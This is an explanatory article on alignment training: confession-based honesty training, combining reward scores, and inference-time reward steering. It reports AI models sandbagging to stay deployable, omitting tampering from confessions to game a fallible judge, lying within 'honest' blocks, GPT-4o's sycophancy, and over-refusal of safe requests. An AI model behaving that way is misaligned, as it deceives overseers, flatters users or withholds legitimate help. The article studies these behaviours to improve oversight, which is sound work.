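A small independent reproduction points to the ability to check one's own work as another explanation. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a similar word-counting task, its confessions became more honest over 100 steps. The trick never appeared on its own, so the prompt had to ask for a word count after each sentence, and the policy often got the count wrong. A program also counted the words to reward the confessions, so the run didn't test whether training with a fallible judge would produce honesty. Most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the prompt told models to number every word before confessing. The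 trained policy stayed honest when prompts mentioned a demanding reviewer or a penalty for failure, but when explicitly told to claim full compliance, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

### How accurate are the confessions?

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI's model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of responses. This headline error rate depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. A model that broke instructions in 5% of its responses and never confessed would have an error rate of only 5%.

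The news article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations, so the result is much weaker than it appears from the 4.4% figure. Across five evaluations of hallucination, meaning made-up information, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it missed about 7% of its hallucinations. It gave a sound answer and rightly didn't confess in 42.2% of cases, but falsely confessed in 11%, which is about a fifth of its sound answers. These proportions are approximate because the published figures add up to 95.3%. A developer who used confessions to find hallucinations would catch most of them, but would also get a fair number of false alarms.

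It's less clear that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well when asked even before any special training. OpenAI's researchers also looked for cases where the model deliberately left something out, and found none before or after training. The remaining mistakes came from ambiguous instructions or errors the model hadn't noticed. If the untrained model wasn't hiding anything in these tests, the training had no dishonesty to remove. The trained model may simply be more thorough. That would still be useful, but we would learn little about how the training would affect a model with a reason to lie.

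Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. They used evaluations unlike the training tasks, and a separate judge that checked for the specific misbehaviour each evaluation was meant to provoke. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model already rarely reported misbehaviour. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed an objective, whereas the untrained model had more often said it was unsure. This counts against the idea that the model had only learned to produce what its training judge rewarded, since the improvement also appeared with a different judge and different questions.

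Results got worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model was told it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions the team inspected, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. These are borderline cases for the scoring system, but they omit the reason for the wrong answers, which is the important part for anyone worried about sandbagging.

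Researchers at Anthropic also found that a separate reward doesn't automatically create a separate set of habits. They trained models to write only honest text inside a specially marked block, hoping that habits of lying elsewhere wouldn't carry over, but the models lied in the block about the same facts that they lied about in ordinary answers. None of the team's variations did better than training the assistant to be honest in normal conversation, which raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five tests. Some of the models had been trained to lie, so the test was harder than OpenAI's.

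Honesty training could also affect the main answer, because OpenAI's method trains the same network to write both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could, in theory, make the model worse at its tasks. It proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so that training the adapter can't change the answer. But sharing one network lets the confession draw on the internal state that produced the answer, including reasoning that the model never wrote down, as Barak and colleagues note. Confessions also worked when the model answered without any written reasoning.

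### When honesty stops paying

The argument for honesty depends on what the judge can detect. In the discussion of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues, a reader described a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering if the model leaves it out, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. The model would then do better to omit the tampering and list a few minor faults, in a confession that would look complete to the judge.

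Barak and colleagues reply that they are working on a heavy penalty for failing to disclose any tampering, and on giving the judge more computation than the policy. In the reader's example, being caught is 50 times less likely than being misunderstood, so its penalty would have to be more than 50 times as large for honesty to earn more reward on average. A stronger judge would help by catching more omissions and understanding more explanations.

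Another reader objects that the model might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, rather than to describe what happened. Both earn the same reward when the person is right, but predicting the person's conclusion can earn more when the evidence is misleading, because it matches the judge's mistake. More training against a judge with consistent blind spots could therefore make confessions less honest. Barak and colleagues think that honesty can become something like a reflex, which even a very capable model couldn't easily suppress. They concede that such a model might add material to its own context to make its later confession inaccurate, and that they don't yet know how to prevent this.

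A confession also covers only what the model identifies as a fault. Barak and colleagues warn that the fixed format of a confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which the model's written reasoning might reveal. In early tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although many of those tests looked for the influence of a hint or bias rather than for wrongdoing.

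ML Safety Newsletter warns that penalising the answers a model confesses to cheating on could ruin the confession method, because the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by hiding its bad behaviour. A dishonest confession could then protect the answer's reward, so the model would no longer be rewarded only for confessing honestly. Developers may still be most tempted to use confessions this way, because it seems a natural way to reduce cheating.

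## How can a single-principle score be combined with a general one?

Anthropic kept its good-for-humanity assistant useful by training one reward model on two kinds of comparisons. A developer can also use two separate reward models and combine their scores, and can then change the balance without retraining either model. The simplest way is to add the scores. Developers have also set a limit on one score, switched between the two, and trained a network to weigh them.

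Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the principle is harmlessness. Response A explains in detail how to produce the most toxic gas. Response B names the dangerous combinations and says what to do after breathing the fumes. Response C refuses. The last three columns show the general score plus a weight $w$ times the principle score.

| Response | General score | Principle score | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 5$ |
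|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

A has the highest general score, and C has the highest principle score. B has a higher weighted sum than A only if $w$ is above 0.83, and a higher one than C only if $w$ is below 3.57, so B ranks first only between those values.

Another rule, which needs no weight, is to discard every response with a principle score below 0 and then choose the one with the highest general score. This also picks B. It can also pick responses that no weighted sum would. If B had scored 1.0 and 0.2, the rule would still choose it, but a weighted sum could not, because the weight would have to be above 1.67 for B to beat A and below 1.54 for B to beat C. The rule requires a meaningful zero for the principle score, which a standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide.

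### Putting the scores on one scale

The range from 0.83 to 3.57 depends on the units of the two scores, which differ greatly between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the insides of reward models, compared two open models on the same pairs of responses. The typical gap between the better and worse response was 4 to 10 points for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If the principle scores in the example were a hundred times smaller, the weight would have to be between 83 and 357. A developer who added the two scores without a weight would then get response A, the same result as without the principle's reward model.

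The usual remedy is to normalise each score before adding. For each prompt, the developer takes the scores of all the sampled responses, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$z_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary offset that a Bradley-Terry model can add for each prompt. In the example, with equal weights, the normalised scores add up to −0.20 for A, 0.45 for B and −0.25 for C, so B ranks highest.

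The order of normalising and adding matters. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO normally adds the rewards first and normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase differences between combinations of rewards. For example, if two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first fails both while the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, which normalise to −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, which normalise to the same numbers, so the policy learns no more from a double success than from a single one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 for the double success. It then rescales the sums across the batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the paper's experiments at NVIDIA, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics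 competition, by up to 6.3% over GRPO, and more of the responses stayed within a length limit.

GDPO has also helped combine a learned preference score with a stricter criterion in image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used a preference reward and a checklist reward for whether the image contained what the prompt asked for. Training on either reward alone made the other worse. Adding them directly let the reward with the larger spread dominate, and it was very hard to find a weight that corrected this. Training with GDPO improved both, and it increased faithfulness to the prompt more than training on the checklist reward alone did.

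Separate normalisation has a weakness of its own, because it stretches small differences as readily as large ones. If every response to a prompt is harmless and the harmlessness scores differ only by noise, dividing by the standard deviation makes the noise as large as a real difference in helpfulness. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, observe that this gets worse during training, since a policy learns some criteria sooner than others. Their method weights each reward by how much it still varies across the batch, relative to its mean:

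$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}{\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}$$

Accuracy on a test of using software tools rose by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two small models and two training algorithms. The formula also divides by the mean, so the weights depend on where each score's zero is set. For a learned reward model without known bounds, the zero has to come from the lowest score in the batch, which makes the weights rather arbitrary. The method seems better suited to formatting than to safety. Once nearly all the responses are safe, the safety reward varies little and its weight falls, although the few remaining violations may be the ones that matter most.

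Even with matched scales, a larger weight doesn't guarantee priority. Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to earn than the other, the policy may pursue the easy one whatever the weights. They recommend making the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

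This rule works for rewards that are never negative. In the example, making the general score conditional on a principle score of at least 0 would give A a general score of 0 and leave C, the refusal, at −1.0. The response that fails the condition would then get a higher general score than one that meets it. A developer who uses this rule with Bradley-Terry scores has to set the substitute score lower than any score a compliant response could get.

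### Adding rules to a general score

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), are a carefully documented example of combining scores by addition. OpenAI designed them to control when a model refuses and how it phrases a refusal. Human annotators had struggled with this. Some, for instance, preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

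The team broke the desired behaviour down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{general}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{general}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons and each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a product of several. The rules depend on the request. An apology followed by a refusal is ideal when someone asks for help with a crime and unacceptable when someone asks how to stop a computer program. There were 18 to 23 of these features for each type of request.

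The developers didn't choose the weights directly. They wrote rules that rank responses, had a language model write four responses of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and fitted the weights so that the total reward reproduced the rankings. For each pair, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the rules rank the cleaning-product answers B first, C second and A last. A single weight on the principle score then has to be at least 2.0 for C to beat A by a point, and at most 2.14 for B to beat C by a point. Fitting therefore takes care of the scale problem, because the weights come out in the units of the general reward model. It also means that the developer has to fit them again whenever the general model changes, but this takes only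 a few minutes on a laptop. When the team set the weights by hand instead, the policies generally refused more safe requests.

An accurate grader is essential. On responses the researchers had labelled themselves, the smallest of four graders judged 43.8% of propositions correctly, the next two 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest, about the size of GPT-4, 93.6%. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests.

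The researchers compared three large policies in a blind evaluation. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only when both are high.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

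Only 70 of the prompts in this evaluation called for a refusal, so the small lead over the helpfulness-only policy may understate the difference in safety. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the helpfulness-only policy avoided unsafe content 69.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human comparisons. These figures come from the grader's own propositions, but two other classifiers, one from OpenAI and one from outside, ranked the policies in the same order. The policy trained on human comparisons was therefore the safest, but it refused about one safe request in seven.

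The human comparisons did even worse at first, producing an early policy that refused every safe request in the team's evaluation. In the human comparison data, which made up about 1% of the reward model's training set, only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal that annotators had marked down. The reward model therefore scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues replaced some responses with bad refusals and retrained the model before making the comparison above. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader checks each response during training and penalises unwanted refusals directly, so no second model has to learn the rules from examples.

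The general reward model still contributed something, since refusals of safe requests rose slightly when the team used the rules alone on safety prompts. Adding the rules to a general reward model that was too cautious cut unnecessary refusals by 16%. Mu and colleagues accept that it would be harder to write propositions for a good essay. They suggest leaving an essay's overall quality to human preferences and using rules for details such as avoiding slang. Rubric-based judges, including the one in NVIDIA's 2026 Nemotron recipe, now apply itemised criteria to a much wider range of tasks.

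### Setting a limit instead of a weight

It's easier to set a limit on acceptable harm than to decide what weight harmlessness should have. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built *Safe RLHF* around such a limit. Annotators ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. Separating the questions made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when another version of the task asked for one overall preference.

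The helpfulness labels trained an ordinary reward model $R$. The others trained a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. If response 1 is the more harmful of the pair, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(C_1 - C_2)\;-\;\ln\sigma(s_1 C_1)\;-\;\ln\sigma(s_2 C_2)$$

where $s$ is 1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the cost model the meaningful zero that a limit requires.

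Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. To do this, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

The number $d$ sets the limit on the average cost at $-d$. If the average cost is above this limit, $\lambda$ rises and training gives more weight to reducing harm. If it is below, $\lambda$ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness.

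The team applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Unsafe responses to its test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model much more helpful. Some of the improvement must have come from new data, since researchers looked for prompts that made the model respond unsafely before the second and third rounds and added them to the data. To better isolate the multiplier's effect, the team also trained first-round policies with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Policies with very high or very low weights did well on one goal but poorly on the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4.

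In theory, a fixed weight could do just as well. If $\lambda$ settles at some value, the objective is a weighted sum with that value as the weight, and Dai and colleagues may not have included it among the seven weights they tried. In practice, learning $\lambda$ during training avoids a search for the right weight and adjusts it as the policy becomes safer.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

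A limit on the average safety cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

The same thing can happen on a single prompt. Suppose a policy can only choose among the three cleaning-product answers, and its average principle score must be at least 0. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives B 56% of the time and the toxic-gas instructions 44% of the time. Its average principle score is exactly 0, and its average general score is 2.17, compared with 1.5 for always giving B. The similar rule at the start of this section applies to every response rather than to the average, so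 it would never allow the toxic-gas instructions.

Peng and colleagues replaced the average cost with the average of $\max(C, 0)$. Safe responses then count as zero however safe they are, so they can't offset unsafe ones. Their method also treats $\lambda$ as a penalty that only rises, up to a cap. GPT-4 judged 72.0% of responses safe when the method was applied to Alpaca-7B, compared with 51.2% for the published Safe RLHF model. The reward model rated the new model more helpful than the original Alpaca, and the Safe RLHF model less helpful than Alpaca. On Llama 3.2 3B, a newer model, the safety figures were 68.6% for their method and 45.9% for Safe RLHF.

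In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) raise a second objection, that the cost model's comparisons and safety labels can conflict. When both responses are safe, the Bradley-Terry term still raises the cost of the slightly riskier one. Five responses to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero. Dai and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Their cost models put 96% of responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. Pandit and colleagues also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. It classed a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the reply mentioned picking a lock.

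Their own cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels and returns a number between 0 and 1. They also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$, a penalty weight of $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. This still constrains the average, and they argue that enforcing a limit on every response would make training brittle. But with a bounded score, safe responses are less able to offset unsafe ones. No safe response can score below 0, so if unsafe responses score close to 1 and the limit is 0.05, at most about 5% of responses can be unsafe.

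The guarantee is only as reliable as the labels. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains anything that could help with malicious use, regardless of what the user intended. This rule makes the labels consistent, but it would probably also label much of ordinary chemistry and computer security unsafe. Developers can also limit cost while a trained model generates text, without changing the policy.

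### Switching between reward models

Meta used a switch for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta trained because the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. Each response gets only one of the two scores:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15\\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

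The scores here range from 0 to 1. At the threshold of 0.15, 89% of the responses the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of unsafe responses, so the rule relied heavily on the tags. After choosing a score, Meta converted it back to an unbounded scale and normalised it.

Switching between the two scores avoids the need to choose weights, but it makes the reward jump at the threshold. A response with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while one that scores 0.16 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness receives only 0.05, so the policy loses reward by becoming safer. On tagged prompts, the rule ignores helpfulness, which is how Anthropic's good-for-humanity policy became evasive. Meta's safety model had some protection against this because helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of its training data. Meta included them because they improved accuracy when both responses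 were safe.

The two models were also less specialised than one would expect from their names. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model chose correctly 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety model chose correctly 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

Later work made the switch adaptive. A router is a small model that picks one reward model from a pool. In 2024, LASER picked one for each batch of prompts and learned from the results during training. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) picks one for each pair of responses. Its router first learns from existing comparisons which reward models tend to judge which kinds of pair correctly. While the policy trains, the router tracks how useful each model is and how uncertain that estimate is. For each pair, it samples a plausible usefulness value for every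 model and uses the model with the highest value, so a model with an uncertain record still gets tried sometimes. The chosen model labels the better response, and the policy trains on that label with DPO.

Using only one reward model for each pair avoids having to add scores or match their scales. It also needs only one reward model call per pair, instead of one for every model in the pool. The resulting policies did better than those trained with any single reward model, with a combination of all of them, or with LASER. But the router selects models by how likely they are to agree with human preferences. With an honesty model and a general one in the pool, it would use the honesty model where that model was more likely to predict people's choices, which isn't necessarily where honesty matters most.

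### Learning the weights

A fixed weight is too rigid if a principle matters more for some requests than others. Safety should count heavily when someone asks about explosives and hardly at all when someone asks for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore let the weights depend on the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 outputs, or heads, which predict human and AI ratings for qualities such as honesty, safety and correctness. A small gating network reads the prompt and sets the weights:

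$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1$$

Most of the 19 ratings rose with length, and no combination of positive weights could have removed that. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen so that the adjusted rating was uncorrelated with the verbosity rating on a reference dataset. Lamparth and colleagues later found that this kind of correction can leave a length bias among responses to the same prompt.

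ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from and 89.3 for a reward model more than 40 times its size. Other models overtook it within months, but its lasting contribution is that a developer can see how much each quality counted towards a score. The gate learned its weights from ordinary comparisons of overall preference, so ArmoRM is best thought of as a general reward model whose score can be broken down by quality. If annotators undervalued honesty, the gate would give it too little weight.

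Good ratings for separate qualities are scarce, so the heads that predict them can be weak. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a general reward model and a multi-attribute one separately, then combined their scores. The combined score helped when they trained a policy with PPO. But when they used it to choose the best of many sampled responses, it did worse than the general model alone, because the weaker multi-attribute model made the combined score less accurate.

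Their solution was to train both on one shared network, with one head for overall preference and others for the attributes. This worked better than separate models in both tests. The overall head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads. Training on the attribute ratings had apparently improved the network's internal representation of the responses, so the overall score already reflected most of what the attribute scores could add. A developer who wants a principle to influence a general score might therefore get much of the benefit by training on both kinds of label, without combining scores afterwards. The experiment covered attributes such as coherence and correctness, which usually agree with overall preference, so the result may not hold for a principle that often conflicts with it.

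*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest model of this type, which has no gate. Its final score is the plain mean of five heads, which score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, rated 20,000 responses on each quality from 1 to 5, and the heads learned to predict the average rating. The larger version, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 69.5% on RewardBench 2 and 73.0% on RM-Bench, and ran about 20 times faster than a judge that writes out its assessment.

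Equal weights are easy to explain, but they still assume that every quality matters equally. A response rated 5 on four qualities and 1 on accuracy has a mean of 4.2, so it ranks above a response rated 4 on all five. That ranking is wrong for a user who needs a correct answer, and a minimum score for accuracy would prevent it.

### Who sets the weights?

In each of these methods, somebody has to decide how much the principle counts. Mu and colleagues fitted their weights automatically to rankings based on written policies about what to refuse and how. They assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on those policies, and say that designing them is outside the scope of their work. In Safe RLHF, the developer chooses the limit and the annotators decide what falls on the unsafe side of zero. In ArmoRM, the balance depends on the judgments of whoever labelled ten preference datasets.

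A limit is probably the easiest of these to discuss in public. People without technical training can have a view on how many unsafe answers in a thousand are acceptable, but not on whether a weight should be 1 or 2. The methods that adjust weights automatically can also include a human decision. For example, He and colleagues multiply their changing weights by fixed priority weights, which a developer sets separately.

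The balance can also shift unintentionally, as it did at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update it describes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".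 User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

The primary signal can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. Suppose it scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the candid answer wins by 0.25. If the thumbs signal's weight rises to 1, the candid answer loses by 0.5. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or separated the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, so its explanation is plausible but not established by experiment.

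OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, as one would expect if the model had learned to please users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model anyway. It has since said it would add one and let concerns about behaviour block a launch. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

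## How are reward scores used at inference time?

A developer can apply a reward model at inference time, without changing the policy's weights, either to choose among finished responses or to steer a response while the policy writes it. The developer can then change the balance between two scores by changing a number instead of training again. By contrast, OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o because training had already built the mixture of reward signals into the model. Applying a reward model at inference time takes more computation for every answer, and it can only produce responses that the policy is able to write.

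### The distribution to aim for

Inference-time methods aim for the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The first section gave the best policy under that penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here the reference model is the policy as it stands. Researchers call $\pi^*$ a tilted distribution and $\beta$ its temperature.

Developers cannot sample directly from the tilted distribution because the normalising sum $Z(x)$ is too large to compute. Inference-time methods instead approximate the distribution by drawing a limited number of samples from the policy and scoring them.

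### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so the arbitrary offset in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect which response is chosen. Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much computation as generating one response, plus 16 calls to the reward model, but a server can generate the responses in parallel to limit the delay.

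Choosing the best response moves the output away from what the policy would normally write. To see how far, rank everything the policy might write by score, and let $u$ be a response's percentile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Assume that the policy never writes the same response twice. A single sample is then equally likely to land at any percentile, while the highest of N samples usually lands near the top. A response at percentile $u$ becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen responses gives the KL divergence:

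$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The true figure is lower when responses can repeat. If a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model prefers "yes", best-of-64 almost always gives "yes", which is a shift of 0.69 nats rather than 3.17. The formula is close for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word.

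The benefit of more samples shrinks quickly. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-N response beats an ordinary sample from the same policy at most N/(N+1) of the time, as judged by the reward model that chose it. If one draws N+1 responses, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best is among the first N with probability N/(N+1). The limit is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 98% for N = 64, so going from 16 samples to 64 takes four times the compute and raises the limit by about four percentage points. The KL divergence from the original policy also grows slowly with N, and reaching 10 nats would take at least 60,000 samples. Best-of-N is hard to beat at smaller divergences, and in several experiments that Beirami and colleagues cite, it had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

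Best-of-N always takes the top score, so the only way to soften it is to draw fewer samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature. The policy writes N responses as before, but the method then picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{\,r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,r_j/\beta}}$$

Suppose a general reward model scores the policy's three answers to the question about cleaning products, giving the toxic-gas instructions 3.0, the useful warning 1.5 and the refusal −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the method picks them with probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. At a temperature of 5, the probability of picking the toxic-gas instructions drops to 0.46. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and at very high temperatures it picks each response with nearly equal probability.

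The paper proves that soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. With a temperature of 1 and 16 samples, the limit is 0.02 nats, so the approximation is nearly perfect. With a temperature of 0.1 and 64 samples, the limit is 86 nats, which guarantees nothing useful. At low temperatures the tilted distribution concentrates on the very best responses the policy could write, and a small sample may not contain any of them.

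### Steering a response as the policy writes it

Choosing among whole responses becomes less efficient as they get longer. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each with an independent 50% chance of being good. Only one answer in 1,024 is good throughout, so best-of-4 finds one about 0.4% of the time. If the policy instead writes four versions of each sentence, and the reward model picks one before the policy continues, each sentence has a 94% chance of being good, and all ten are good 52% of the time. The policy writes the same amount of text either way. But the reward model has to judge each sentence before the rest of the answer exists, which ordinary reward models aren't built to do.

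Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, made the choice at every token. At each step, their method takes the policy's $k$ most likely next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and asks the reward model to score the result. A candidate token $v$ then gets a total of

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v\mid \text{text so far}) + w\cdot r(\text{text so far},\, v)$$

where LM is the policy's own score for the token and $w$ sets the strength of the steering. The method either takes the token with the highest total or samples among the candidates. With $k = 10$, each new token needs ten reward-model scores.

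Khanov and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with prompts from HH-RLHF. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with ordinary decoding, though a percentage increase means little when the score's zero point is arbitrary. In a more informative comparison, GPT-4 rated the steered response better than or equal to the ordinary one in 64.33% of cases. Increasing $w$, the weight on the reward, raised the average reward up to a point and then lowered it. The researchers suspect that a large weight favours tokens that raise the reward immediately over those that lead to a good complete answer.

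Another cause is that the reward model learned only from complete responses. An opening such as "The most dangerous combination is" could lead to a warning or to instructions, but it is bad if judged as a complete answer. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag et al., 2025) found that ARGS struggled to write long responses and often produced gibberish as they went on. One remedy is to finish the response for each candidate token and score the result, but this is slow. In the paper's test, a method of this kind took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, even though it looked only 20 tokens ahead, while ARGS took 7.7 seconds.

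Xu and colleagues instead trained a reward model that scores tokens directly. It has the form of a language model $\pi_r$, and the reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that $\pi_r$ gives its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \ln \pi_r(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. The training data are ordinary comparisons of complete responses, and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. At inference time, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each next token and rescales:

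$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a story has reached "He decided to", and the policy gives "steal" a probability of 0.5, "smile" 0.3 and "wait" 0.2. If a reward model trained for harmlessness gives them 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35, then with $\beta = 1$ the combined probabilities are 0.09 for "steal", 0.65 for "smile" and 0.25 for "wait".

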